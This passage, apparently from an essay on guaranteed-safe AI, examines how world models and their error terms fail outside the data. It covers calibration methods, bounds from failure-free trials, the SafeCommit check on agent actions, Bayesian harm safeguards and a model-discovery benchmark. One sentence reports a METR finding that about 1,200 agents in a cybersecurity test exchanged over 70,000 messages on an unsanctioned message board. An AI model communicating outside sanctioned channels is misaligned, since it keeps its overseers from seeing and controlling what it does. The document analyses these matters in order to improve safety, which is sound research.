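In the previous section's example, the room was 0.6 °C colder than predicted when it was −1 °C outside, σ was 0.5 °C and ℓ was 5 °C of outdoor temperature. A night at −21 °C is four length scales away from that measurement. The estimated discrepancy there is zero to three decimal places, and the 95% interval runs from −0.98 to 0.98 °C. Far from the data, the estimate is just the prior. With the same σ, the interval would be the same if the measured error had been 3 °C or if nobody had taken a measurement. If the statistician had chosen 1 °C for σ, the interval would be twice as wide.

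With more measurements, the data are informative slightly further away. If the new condition is one length scale from the nearest measurement, adding a second exact measurement one length scale further back lowers the remaining variance from 63% to 55%. If the new condition is three length scales away, the second measurement makes practically no difference. In theory, exact measurements at every point of an interval would determine the discrepancy everywhere, but only because this covariance rule makes functions so smooth that any piece of one determines the rest. Nobody would seriously believe that of a model's errors.

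The length scale is an assumption too. If ℓ is 20 °C instead of 5 °C, the night at −21 °C is only one length scale away and the interval becomes narrower, although the statistician has learned nothing new about cold nights. She can estimate ℓ from her logs, but the estimate reflects only how fast the error changes across the temperatures she logged. The error may change much faster in severe cold if heat starts to escape by another route.

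Distances also add up across conditions. If a situation differs from a measured one by half a length scale in one condition, the measurement leaves 22% of the prior variance. If it differs by that much in each of 36 conditions, it is three length scales away, and almost all of the prior variance remains. A heated room has only a handful of relevant conditions, but city traffic has many. A day that looks ordinary in every condition may therefore be far from all the data, unless the modeller can say which conditions don't matter.

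Woody and colleagues conclude that when the goal is to estimate physical parameters for extrapolation, there is no need to infer the discrepancy at all, since doing so only improves interpolation. They update the prior for the parameters directly, with a loss function that measures the misfit between simulator and data:

$$p_w(\theta \mid y) \propto \exp\big(-w\,l(y,\theta)\big)\,\pi(\theta)$$

Here *l* is the loss, π the prior, and *w* the weight given to the data. The analyst describes the kinds of discrepancy she considers possible, simulates data with them, and adjusts *w* until the intervals for θ contain the target value as often as they should. This seems a more honest way to express uncertainty about a parameter than fitting a wrong model with great confidence. But it doesn't provide the safety margin, because the simulator can still be wrong in new conditions even when its parameters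 are right. As in every calibration method, the analyst must also make assumptions about the form of the discrepancy.

### Quantities that nobody has measured

So far, the data and the prediction have concerned the same quantity under different conditions, but a safety specification often concerns a different quantity from the one measured. Suppose a water pipe runs through an outside wall of the heated building and must not freeze. The engineers have thermometer readings from the room but none from the pipe, and the room is half a degree colder than predicted. They can't tell from this discrepancy alone whether the pipe is colder or warmer than predicted. If the cause is damaged insulation between the pipe and the outdoors, the pipe is colder too. If the cause is that the insulation between the room and the pipe is too thin, more heat reaches the pipe and it is warmer.

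Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) make this argument in general form in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*. They call the outcome that a decision depends on the quantity of interest. Usually nobody has observed it in the relevant situation, or there would be no need to predict it. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method adds a discrepancy term for the observed output, and one could add another for the quantity of interest. But the data only inform the first term, so nobody can calibrate or test the second, and there is generally no direct way to derive the second from the first.

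Their remedy is to put the error inside the model, at the place where it arises. Many physical models combine a theory that nobody doubts in the relevant setting, such as conservation of energy, with less reliable parts, such as a formula for how well a wall conducts heat. If τ<sub>m</sub> is the unreliable part and ε<sub>m</sub> a random term for its error, then

$$\mathcal{R}(u,\tau_m+\varepsilon_m)=0, \qquad y=\mathcal{Y}(u,\tau_m+\varepsilon_m), \qquad q=\mathcal{Q}(u,\tau_m+\varepsilon_m)$$

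The first equation is the reliable theory, which determines the state *u* of the system. The second gives the observed output *y*, and the third gives the quantity of interest *q*. The same error term appears in all three, so measurements of *y* can help estimate it, and the theory can then be used to calculate its effect on *q*. In the building, the engineers would attach one error to each layer of insulation. They might not be able to identify which layer is at fault from room temperatures alone, but the uncertainty about the pipe would then include both possibilities.

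This allows some extrapolation to new systems. Oliver and colleagues require each unreliable part of a model to stay within the range in which engineers have calibrated and tested it, but that range may depend little on the system as a whole. For example, predicting how a new building responds to a load requires a formula for how its material deforms. The formula depends on local conditions such as strain and temperature, so tests on small samples can support it even if nobody has built a building of that shape.

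A small simulated example from Oliver and colleagues shows how much extrapolation depends on knowing the cause of a model's error. A mass hangs on a spring with a damper, and the modeller wants to predict its maximum velocity when the mass is 5, but she has noisy position measurements only for masses of 1 and 2. Her model gives the damper a constant coefficient, whereas the coefficient in the simulated "real" system changes as the damping fluid warms up. Oliver and colleagues consider three modellers with different knowledge.

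The first modeller trusts the model and only fits its constants. She gets a narrow posterior and a spring constant close to the true one. However, several of the measurements she fitted are extremely improbable under the fitted model, so she has to reject it. The second modeller suspects the damper but doesn't know what is wrong with it. If she let the damping coefficient vary at random, she would fit the data well, but she would have no reason to think that the same variation applies to a heavier mass. Oliver and colleagues conclude that she cannot extrapolate, however good the fit is.

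The third modeller has noticed that the damper gets warm. She reasons that a heavier mass loses energy more slowly, which should heat the fluid less and make the coefficient vary less. A prediction for a heavier mass that uses the variation found at a mass of 1 should therefore be cautious. She checks her reasoning by fitting the two data sets separately, and the standard deviation of the coefficient falls from about 0.041 at a mass of 1 to 0.023 at a mass of 2. Her prediction for a mass of 5 gives the true velocity a reasonable probability. She has the same measurements and equations as the second modeller, but she can extrapolate because she also knows that the damper gets warm.

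Oliver and colleagues defined the "real" system themselves, so the explanation was bound to be right. If the damper had also leaked under heavier masses, neither data set would have shown it. They concede that their method may miss an unrecognised phenomenon or an error in the theory everyone took to be reliable.

For AI safety, the remedy best suits world models with separate parts that people can read. An auditor can attach an error to the heat-loss term of a generated room equation and trace its effect on the pipe. A neural network that predicts the next state directly has no boundary between reliable theory and doubtful formula, so there is no obvious place to put the error. A hybrid might work better. If a network supplies only the heat-loss coefficient and a written equation conserves energy, the network's errors enter through a single term, which engineers can test separately.

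### A prediction beyond the data that worked

*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) offers the best evidence that calibration can support predictions outside the range of its data. Its example is the mirrors used in extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which chip makers use to print very fine patterns with 13.5-nanometre light. The mirrors consist of thin layers of molybdenum and silicon separated by boron nitride. Heat makes the layers diffuse into each other, so the mirrors reflect less light. Experiments at high temperatures are expensive and can damage the samples, so engineers would like to predict the results from experiments at lower temperatures.

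The simulator gives the reflectance η after heating to temperature *T* for a time *t*, with *D* as the damage from the heat:

$$\eta = 0.68\,e^{-D}, \qquad D = 0.28\,e^{-\theta_1}\,\sqrt{t}\;e^{(T-350)\,(1/120\,-\,\theta_2/150)}$$

The parameter θ₁ describes how strongly the barriers block diffusion, and θ₂ describes how diffusion depends on temperature. Among other things, the formula leaves out roughness, uneven films and sudden structural changes when stress is released.

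Li and Xiong build on the decomposition of the discrepancy that the previous section mentioned. They subtract the simulator's output at many parameter values from each measurement, and divide the difference into three parts. For one parameter with true value θ<sub>p</sub>, it is

$$\delta(x,\theta)=\alpha(x)+\beta(x)(\theta-\theta_p)+(\theta-\theta_p)^2\,\omega(x,\theta)$$

The first part, α, is the error that remains at the true parameter value. The second is the error from using a wrong value, to the extent that it grows in proportion to how wrong the value is. The third, new in this paper, covers effects that are not proportional. All three parts are functions with Gaussian process priors.

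This alone would not identify the parameter, since α could compensate for any error in it. The analyst therefore fixes the integral of α over a chosen region in advance, which amounts to fixing the simulator's average error there at the true parameter value. She needs one such constant for each parameter, and Li and Xiong suggest using zero if she has no information. They also require ω to average zero over the same region, and the average error to change when the parameter is wrong. Under these conditions, they prove that the parameter and all three functions are identifiable.

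Setting the constant to zero means assuming that the simulator, with its true parameters, overestimates as much as it underestimates in the chosen region. For the simple machine in the previous section, which always does less work than its ideal version, a constant of zero over efforts from 0 to 4 would give an efficiency of about 0.57 instead of 0.65.

Li and Xiong report that their method is not very sensitive to this choice. In one simulated test, the true parameter was 2 and the correct constant was −11/30, and the estimate stayed close to 2 as they varied the constant from −1 to 1. That is more puzzling than reassuring, because with unlimited data the constraint implies an estimate of about 1.32 when the constant is 1. Something else must have held the estimate near 2, and it may have been the design of the test. The simulator's formula contains a term proportional to (θ − 2)², which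 has exactly the form of the third part of the decomposition when θ<sub>p</sub> is 2. Also, in all of their simulated examples, the true value is the midpoint of the range the prior allows, so a method that tended to favour the middle would have done well too.

The mirror data are a better test, because no one designed the reality to suit the method. A Chinese lithography company supplied 100 observations at temperatures between 250 and 500 degrees. Li and Xiong set the average discrepancy to zero in two temperature bands, 250 to 375 and 375 to 400. They trained five methods on the samples heated to 400 degrees or less, and predicted the reflectance of the rest:

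| Method | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Share of 90% intervals containing the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and O'Hagan | 0.0303 | 0.0244 | 97.5% |
| Orthogonal Gaussian process | 0.0232 | 0.0197 | 60% |
| Bayesian projected calibration | 0.1132 | 0.1075 | 0% |
| Decomposition without the third part | 0.0276 | 0.0222 | 100% |
| Full decomposition | 0.0109 | 0.0095 | 100% |

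The full decomposition had less than half the root mean squared error of its nearest rival. An error of about 0.01 is small on a scale where reflectance in the simulator never exceeds 0.68. The two methods that define the best parameter by its fit within the data, the orthogonal Gaussian process and projected calibration, gave concentrated posteriors for the parameters, but their intervals contained only 60% and none of the measurements, respectively. Concentrated posteriors were evidently no sign that a method would extrapolate well.

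For a safety guarantee, the last column matters more than the first two. Kennedy and O'Hagan's original method already did well there, even with a nearly flat posterior for both parameters. Li and Xiong argue that their method succeeded because it recovered the physical parameters, but nobody can observe the true values, so the result supports this explanation only indirectly. The result also comes from a single split of data that they had modified to protect the company's secrets.

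The prediction above 400 degrees relied mostly on outside knowledge that heat speeds up diffusion. The simulator expresses this as an exponential function that continues to apply at higher temperatures. Within the range that Li and Xiong allowed for θ₂, the damage term grows by a factor of between 1.3 and 1.9 from 400 to 500 degrees, so the data at lower temperatures were needed only to narrow down θ₂ within that range. The zero averages helped to separate the parameters from the discrepancy. Above 400 degrees, the discrepancy gradually returned to its prior, as any Gaussian process does. The intervals there therefore depend on the assumption that the simulator's omissions cause errors of about the same size as at lower temperatures. If the stress in the layers had released suddenly at 450 degrees, nothing in the training data would have indicated it beforehand.

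### When the AI changes the situations

The engineers could check their prediction because someone had heated mirrors to 500 degrees and accepted the damage. Nobody can black out a country to test a world model's predictions of blackouts, or release a pathogen to test a model of epidemics. The situations that a safety guarantee most needs to cover are often those in which no one may collect data. Records of past catastrophes help, but those catastrophes are few and happened before the AI system existed.

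The AI also changes the situations in which it acts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that inputs naturally drift over long periods and that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations itself. The paper therefore says that one should "assume" a distribution shift, meaning that the situations in deployment will differ from those in the data.

Past data can fail to cover the situations in which the AI will act for two reasons. First, the AI may act differently from whoever was in control when the data were collected. If the old thermostat always kept the rooms between 18 and 20 °C, there is no record of how the building behaves when a new controller lets it cool to 17 °C at night and reheats it quickly before dawn. Second, people may respond to the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used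 to them. Data from the first year would then no longer describe how people drive around these cars.

The first kind of shift is easier to handle, since the verifier knows the controller and can work out which states it will visit. Engineers can compare those states with their data before deployment and collect more data where it is safe. The second kind depends on people's reactions to a system they haven't encountered yet. A physical simulator has an advantage here because heat diffuses the same way whether or not an AI controls the heater.

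### How many clean trials a rare disaster needs

One might hope to do without extrapolation by testing the system, or its world model, very many times in realistic conditions. Suppose each trial fails independently with probability *p*. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

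The statistical rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in ten on the failure rate after thirty trials without a failure. A bound of one in a million requires three million such trials.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without intervention, its failure rate in the same operating domain is probably less than one per million miles. "Probably" has to be read loosely, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is three per million miles, and lowering it to one takes three million failure-free miles.

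A car company can drive that far. But suppose society will accept a one in 10,000 chance per year that an AI controller causes a national blackout. Showing directly that a controller meets this standard would take 30,000 years of operation without such a blackout, or 300 years on each of 100 grids. If the grids all run the same software, their trials may not be independent. A fault that appears only in a rare kind of solar storm could affect every grid on the same day, and until then, years without a blackout would be very little evidence about how the software handles such storms.

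The bound also covers only the mix of situations in the trials. Suppose three million trials all succeed, but one in every thousand situations in deployment is of a kind the trials never included. The trials bound the failure rate in familiar situations at one in a million. They don't rule out a 100% failure rate in the new situations, so the overall bound is about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times weaker. Another three million trials of the old kind would not lower that overall bound.

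A world model is supposed to help with this by using theory where trials are impossible. But if the only evidence for the world model is its record of accurate predictions, the same arithmetic applies to that record. Three thousand predictions accurate to within 0.4 °C show that larger errors occur in at most about one in a thousand similar cases, but not how large an error could be in a different kind of case.

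### Bringing the data closer

Developers can also try to narrow the gap with a staged deployment, letting the system into new conditions a little at a time and collecting data at each stage. This might work because, under the Gaussian process, the standard deviation of the discrepancy half a length scale beyond the last measurement is only 47% of its prior value. If the logs stop at −5 °C and ℓ is 5 °C, the engineers could approve the controller down to −7.5 °C, measure the error there and repeat the process. They would reach −21 °C in seven steps, and until then the old thermostat would take over below the approved temperature.

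Staged deployment requires that problems build up gradually and that early errors are survivable. Some situations arise only at scale, and a hundred autonomous cars in a city reveal little about how people will drive when half of all cars are autonomous. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*, so another *n* trials could still bring three failures on average. If each stage doubles the total number of trials, the evidence from earlier stages leaves room for three failures at every stage. This may be acceptable for false alarms, but not for catastrophes that must never happen even once.

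*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests the related measure of verifying a system for a limited period and letting it continue only if a new verification succeeds. Otherwise the system shuts down or goes into a safe mode. A shorter period leaves less time for the world to drift away from the data and makes the proof easier. However, somebody has to update the world model between periods, and the safe mode must be safe. Shutting down can itself be dangerous, for example when the system is controlling a moving car.

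Restricting the operating domain keeps the AI within the conditions that the data cover. This is simple for the heated rooms, where the controller may act only when the outdoor temperature is between −5 and 15 °C and must hand over when a thermometer reads outside that range. Oliver and colleagues' approach makes such limits less restrictive, because they can apply to each doubtful part of the model instead of to the whole system. A controller could then run an unfamiliar building, provided that every wall stays within the temperatures at which engineers have tested its material.

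They also say that defining this range is a research problem for some models. Strain and temperature are easy to measure, but no instrument shows when drivers have begun to treat autonomous cars differently. Restricting an AI to familiar situations also makes it of little use in new kinds of emergency, though handling those may be the reason for building it.

The remaining option is proxy experiments, in which developers test something safe and use theory to apply the result to the dangerous case. Oliver and colleagues describe a pyramid of experiments. At the bottom are many cheap tests that each involve one doubtful part of the model, such as measuring a fluid's viscosity in a small instrument. Towards the top are a few expensive tests on systems that resemble the real one. The bottom tests are best for calibration, while the top ones can reveal phenomena that appear only when the parts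 work together. The modellers then have to ask whether the quantity of interest is sensitive to anything that none of the tests would have detected. If it is, the prediction is only as good as the prior knowledge about it.

Dividing a system into parts can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the standard example of two redundant components that fail independently. If each fails in at most one case in a thousand, both fail together in at most one in a million. Supporting this bound takes about 3,000 trials of each component without a failure, instead of three million trials of the pair. The reduction depends on the assumption that the failures are independent. If fog disables both a car's camera and its laser scanner once in 10,000 cases, the true rate of joint failure is a hundred times higher than the calculated rate, and there is a 74% chance that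 3,000 trials of the pair would not reveal the problem.

Proxy experiments therefore suit systems whose parts interact according to well-understood laws. On a power grid, the laws of electric circuits hold at any load, so engineers can test relays on a bench and calculate how the relays would behave in a blackout that has never happened. But the blackout may also depend on how electricity traders bid once an AI controls the storage, and engineers have no similarly reliable law for predicting those bids from an experiment with volunteers.

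## Errors that nobody wrote into the discrepancy term

If electricity traders bid differently once an AI controls the storage, a grid model with no equation for their bids will be wrong. According to the mogp-emulator documentation, the discrepancy term should cover such omissions, even "features that we do not know that we should include". The errors it can cover in practice depend on its mathematical form.

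The usual discrepancy term is a smooth function δ(*x*) added to a measured output. It can represent an error that changes gradually with the recorded conditions *x* and is the same whenever those conditions recur. A draughty wall causes an error like this, because the extra heat loss grows steadily as it gets colder outside. With enough data, a Gaussian process with the covariance rule used so far can approximate any continuous function of *x* within the range of the data. But many errors aren't functions of *x*, change too suddenly, or affect something the simulator doesn't output.

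### Errors outside its reach

A variable may be missing from *x*. For the first five years of the Large Electron Positron collider near Geneva, nobody suspected that trains affected its measurements of the mass of the Z boson. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, recounts that better monitoring then revealed odd variations in the accelerator's magnetic field, which physicists traced to current leaking from a railway line and flowing through the vacuum pipe. A discrepancy that depends only on the accelerator's settings has one value per setting, whether or not a train is passing. If trains passed during a tenth of the measurements and shifted the result by *s*, the fitted discrepancy would be 0.1*s*, which is wrong by 0.9*s* whenever a train passes. The evaluation organisation METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that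 about 1,200 agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. A world model that treated the agents as isolated would have had no variable for that board.

An error may also appear abruptly. Suppose the room is warmed by a heat pump that shuts down when the outside temperature falls below −10 °C, leaving the room 4 °C colder than the model predicts. The statistician measures the error exactly at −9 °C, finds that it is zero, and uses the same prior as before, with σ at 0.5 °C and ℓ at 5 °C. Her 95% interval at −11 °C runs from −0.38 to 0.38 °C, but the true error is about 21 standard deviations from her estimate. More measurements above −10 °C would only make the interval narrower.

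Some systems depend on past conditions that the model omits. Thick stone walls may cool during a frosty week and then draw heat out of the room for days. The model's errors then differ between two days with the same indoor temperature, outdoor temperature and heater setting, depending on the week before. A discrepancy term that depends only on today's conditions averages over these histories. The errors also persist, so ten daily readings after a frost provide much less evidence than ten independent ones.

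The discrepancy term also fails to catch errors in how the model predicts the effects of an intervention. Suppose people switch on the lights when they arrive, and their body heat warms the room by 1 °C. A model trained on the logs may attribute the warming to the lights. Its predictions match the logs whether the lights are on or off, so the estimated discrepancy is zero, and more logs make the statistician more certain of that estimate. If a controller then switches on the lights to heat an empty room, the prediction is 1 °C too high. The logs determine the model's average error when people bring about the conditions *x*, but the guarantee must cover its error when the controller brings them about.

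Finally, the model's outputs may not include the harmful outcome. If the heater burns gas and its flue is blocked, carbon monoxide can build up while every temperature prediction is perfect. Neither a discrepancy term for temperature nor a specification written in terms of temperature covers this harm.

Adding an output for harm helps only if harm is recorded correctly. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* compares a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are correct, both theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative probability. If the carbon monoxide alarm fails, the theory about records will fit the data better.

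Modellers can deal with each of these errors once they suspect it. They can record passing trains, give the heat pump its own switching rule, or run a randomised test of the lights. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (Smyl, 2025) describes state augmentation, which adds extra variables to a model and infers them from the data. For the stone walls, the extra variable would be their temperature. The paper also says that errors which aren't smooth may require specially designed covariance rules. But modellers have to know that the heat pump shuts down before they can design a rule for it.

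### Two ways to miss the truth

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) separates the risk of a surprise from the risk that calibration covers. Its system checks the actions of an AI agent that works from stored memories. Suppose the agent plans to delete a folder that, according to its memory, contains temporary files. The system lists "worlds", which are possible states of affairs that matter for safety. In one, the folder is still temporary. In another, colleagues have since started to keep shared results there. The system scores how badly each world fits the evidence and discards those that score above a threshold. It lets the agent delete the folder only if this is safe in every remaining world. Otherwise it looks for more evidence, such as who owns the folder, or declines to act.

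The true world can be missing from the remaining set because nobody listed it or because the threshold wrongly excluded it. Let β be the largest probability that it was never listed, and α the largest probability that calibration discards it when it was. Then

$$P(\text{true world missing}) \le \beta + (1-\beta)\,\alpha \le \alpha + \beta$$

If the system correctly judges which actions are safe in each world, it can take an unsafe action only if the true world is missing. The same bound therefore applies to unsafe actions.

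Suppose α is 0.001 and β is 0.05. The total is then at most 0.05095, or about one in 20, compared with one in 1,000 from the calibration alone. Reducing α tenfold would lower the bound by less than 2%, while halving β would lower it by almost half.

Calibration data help only with α. The system sets its threshold from the scores of the true worlds in past cases, and an α of 0.001 requires at least 999 such cases. These scores can't be used to estimate β, because a world that nobody listed has no score. Akewar and Ranjan say that estimating β requires audits of the lists, or studies in which researchers know the true world.

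They tested the effect of omissions in a simulation with α set to 5%, deliberately leaving the true world off the list in some cases:

| Cases with the true world omitted | Unsafe actions | Bound α + β |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| 5.0% | 6.2% | 10.0% |
| 10.1% | 10.1% | 15.1% |

The bound held, but roughly three quarters of the omissions led to an unsafe action, and the rate at which the system declined to act stayed at 0.0%. With the true world omitted, a wrong action could be safe in every remaining world, so the system had no basis for declining.

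The decomposition also applies to a calibrated simulator. The list is then the set of errors that the discrepancy prior allows, and β is the probability that the real error is of some other kind, such as a heat pump shutting down. An auditor could try to estimate β by checking past cases. By the rule of three, bounding β at 5% takes about 60 independent cases without an omission, and bounding it at 0.1% takes about 3,000. However, she can count only the omissions she recognises, and in the collider's first five years an auditor would have approved a list that omitted trains.

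### When the true theory has no prior weight

Bayesian guarantees that consider many theories at once make the same assumption. Besides the bound described earlier, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* proves a stronger one, which uses a shortlist. The overseer ranks her theories by posterior probability and keeps theory *i* if

$$P(i \mid \text{data}) \;\ge\; c \sum_{j\,\text{ranked no lower than}\,i} P(j \mid \text{data})$$

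where *c* is a cut-off that she chooses. As before, *i*\* is the true theory and *P(i\*)* its prior weight. If *c* is less than δ*P(i\*)*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is on the shortlist at every time step, and therefore

$$P(\text{harm} \mid i^{*}, \text{data}, \text{action}) \;\le\; \max_{i\,\in\,\text{shortlist}} P(\text{harm} \mid i, \text{data}, \text{action})$$

With the earlier prior weight of 0.001 and δ of 0.01, the cut-off must be below 0.00001. If the true theory has zero prior weight, no positive cut-off is small enough.

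More data do not solve this problem. When the observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on the listed theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, a measure of how poorly one distribution predicts data from another, but these theories can still be badly wrong about harm. Suppose a heater always fails when the mains voltage is low, which happens on one day in a hundred. Every theory on the overseer's list gives the heater a constant daily failure rate of 0.1%, 1% or 10%. With enough data, the posterior settles on 1%. On a low-voltage day she would calculate a bound of 1%, while the true probability of failure is 100%.

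Even when the true theory is among the candidates, meeting the guarantee can rule out most actions. The paper tests its shortlist in a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which a machine explodes if the reward is too high. There are 1,024 candidate theories, always including the true one. With equal prior weights, a 95% guarantee requires a cut-off below about 0.00005. The safeguard rejected almost every action when the cut-off was close to zero, but it rarely intervened when the cut-off was close to one, and explosions were frequent.

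The paper lists as an open problem whether bounds could rest on partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong. If they could, the overseer might not need a complete and correct theory of the world on her list, but she would still need an explanation that includes the low voltage.

### How often experts are surprised

Repeated measurements of physical constants offer some evidence on how large β might be, because their published uncertainties can be checked against later results. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, found that these uncertainties consistently understated the actual errors. They used a surprise index, the share of new results that lie more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old one. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*,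 report that the index should be 2% if errors follow a normal distribution but was actually between about 10% and 40%. The 2% benchmark is slightly too low because new measurements have errors too. If a new measurement is 1.8 times as precise as the old one, accurate uncertainties would produce an index of about 4%, still well below the observed range.

Henrion and Fischhoff describe Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge, which was off by three standard deviations because he relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air. They also describe a particle physics parameter for which six measurements before 1973 agreed reasonably well. More accurate measurements since then have differed from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations, and the experimental procedures did not explain the difference.

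Bailey's later study covered 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He took pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference by their combined uncertainty:

| Field | Differ by more than 3 standard uncertainties | Differ by more than 5 | Multiple needed to include 95% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical constants | 14% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Nuclear physics | 8.2% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
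| Particle physics | 7.5% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Medicine | 7.4% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 23% | 12% | 9.0 |
| Normal distribution | 0.27% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |

The constants are a sample of only seven quantities, and Newton's gravitational constant accounts for part of their poor results. Still, the pattern holds in every field, and important quantities did no better than others.

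These figures include every miss, even those caused by careless estimates of known errors, so they overstate β. But the researchers were measuring single numbers under conditions they controlled, which is easier than predicting how an AI system's actions will affect a city. A β of 5% therefore doesn't look pessimistic for a new world model.

Experience can bring the rate down. Bailey found that large disagreements were much rarer when the six most active national laboratories measured physical standards such as length and mass, but not when the same laboratories did chemical analysis. Hammitt and Shlyakhter note that meteorologists' forecasts of rain and temperature are well calibrated because they make many similar forecasts and soon find out whether they were right. A world model used for daily decisions could improve in the same way, but one used to rule out a catastrophe would get no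 such feedback.

### Wider intervals, checks and ensembles

The simplest way to allow for unforeseen errors is to widen the intervals. In weather forecasting, according to Smyl, modellers add random noise to the simulator's equations to represent its errors. Too little noise leads to overconfidence, while too much discards useful information from the simulator. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, proposed using past errors to decide how much to widen an interval. He treated the reported standard deviation as too small by an unknown factor and estimated from old data how that factor varies. The chance of an error beyond two standard deviations then rises from 5% to about 25% for physical measurements and to almost 50% for projections of population and energy use.

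This helps with errors in a measured output, but the intervals soon become too wide to be useful if the guarantee has to be strong. On the curve that Bailey fitted to the physical constants, an interval that includes 99.9% of cases extends about 38 standard deviations in each direction, compared with 3.3 for a normal distribution. In the calibration example, the room model's error at 4 °C outside had a standard deviation of 0.40 °C. An interval of 38 standard deviations would therefore allow an error of 15 °C either way, but the room's permitted range is only 4 °C wide. Nobody knows whether a room model's unexpected errors are distributed like those of physical constants. Wider temperature intervals also provide no protection against carbon monoxide.

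Statisticians can also use model criticism, which means looking for patterns in a model's errors that would be absent if the model were correct. This would reveal the effect of the stone walls, because the room would be colder than predicted for several days in a row. It would also reveal the effect of the low voltage, if anyone had recorded the voltage. But the heat pump error doesn't appear in logs that stop at −9 °C, and the lighting error doesn't appear until someone switches the lights on in an empty room. Criticism therefore works best together with new experiments. Bailey quotes the advice that scientists should change every condition that might affect the result, "and some that do not". He adds that nobody can change all the apparatus, methods, theory and researchers at once, so some systematic error may always remain.

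Another reply is to use an ensemble, a collection of different models, and accept an action only if it is safe in all of them. This lowers β to the extent that the models have different omissions. Models built by people with the same training may share the same omissions, and agreement between them can then be misleading. For example, measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 agreed on a value 17 km/s below the one accepted today. A modeller can go further and use a set of possible behaviours too large for any list of models to cover, but she still has to decide what the set includes.

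### AI systems that search for missing structure

AI systems might find omissions that people overlook. They can propose and test thousands of model structures, and the best of them now do much of this work well. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tests this directly with a benchmark of 80 simulated systems from 20 domains, including ecology, chemical kinetics and networks. A program generates each system's equations from a private seed, so an AI agent cannot have seen them in its training data.

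The agent is told what it can measure and control, but not how many hidden variables there are or how the variables interact. It chooses a limited set of experiments and writes candidate models, and a separate program estimates their coefficients. The benchmark scores only the agent's final model, testing it on conditions outside the ordinary range, on interventions, and on runs several times longer than usual. In systems without randomness, the agent succeeds if the model's error in the worst of these groups is below a tenth of the system's variation. A safety guarantee would need a world model to be accurate in similar situations.

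GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The other seven language models solved between 17 and 24. On the 64 systems without randomness, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 31, while nine older statistical and neural methods solved 14 between them. The leading agents are useful for finding structure, but they often miss it.

In most of the 490 failed attempts, the agent had enough data but wrote the wrong equations. Ji and colleagues tested this by fitting the true equations, with unknown coefficients, to the data from the experiments the agent had run in each attempt. The fitted equations passed the tests in 268 cases when the fit started from random values, and in another 180 when it started from the true coefficients. The experiments were inadequate in only the remaining 42 cases.

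Hidden variables were part of the difficulty. Excluding networks, agents solved 71% of deterministic dynamical systems without hidden variables and 23% of those with at least one. But when Ji and colleagues tested four of the agents again on 18 systems with hidden variables, this time with all those variables measured, the agents still failed in 55 of 72 attempts. Knowing which variables interact was not enough either. In a network with twelve nodes, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash both found all sixteen connections, but only GPT-6 Astra found equations that predicted the network's behaviour. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash failed because it assumed that every effect was linear.

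Agents also tended to judge their models by how well they fitted the data. In one ecological system, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash revised its model and reduced the error on its own experiments by 76%, but the error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. The revised equations let a population grow without limit under conditions that the agent had never tried. In 235 of the 510 attempts with more than one submitted model, the final model predicted worse than an earlier one. A developer who chose between world models by their fit to past data could make the same mistake.

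An ensemble of agents would do better than any single one, but not by enough. For 54 of the 80 systems, at least one of the nine agents succeeded. If a developer put all nine final models on her list of candidates, the list would lack an adequate model for the other 26 systems, which corresponds to a β of about 33%. With GPT-6 Astra alone, β would be 40%. This count is harsh because the pass mark is strict, the agents couldn't run their own code, and each contributed only one model, whereas a system designed for the task could keep many candidates. But the benchmark is also more generous than modeling a city or an economy, where nobody can guarantee that the modeling language can express the true equations or that the budget is large enough to identify them. In the benchmark, the agents wrote their models in the same language that generated the systems, and each budget was large enough to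 identify the equations.

Benchmarks of this kind could still supply some of the missing evidence about β. Researchers can generate systems with known equations, hide the equations from the people or agents who build the models, and count how often the truth is missing from the resulting list. The count would apply to systems like those the generator produces. For a building or a chemical plant, engineers could make the generator reasonably realistic by including, for example, heat pumps that shut down and walls that store heat. For a world model that includes people and institutions, they would first have to know what kinds of surprise to generate.

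## From a bound on model error to a bound on harm

Even if modellers can state how likely their world model is to be wrong, a verifier still has to turn that into a probability of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a simple example in reply to the objection that the world may be too complex to model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy (a rule for choosing actions) is provably safe in the model for *n* steps. Then the policy is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>.

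### How small errors add up

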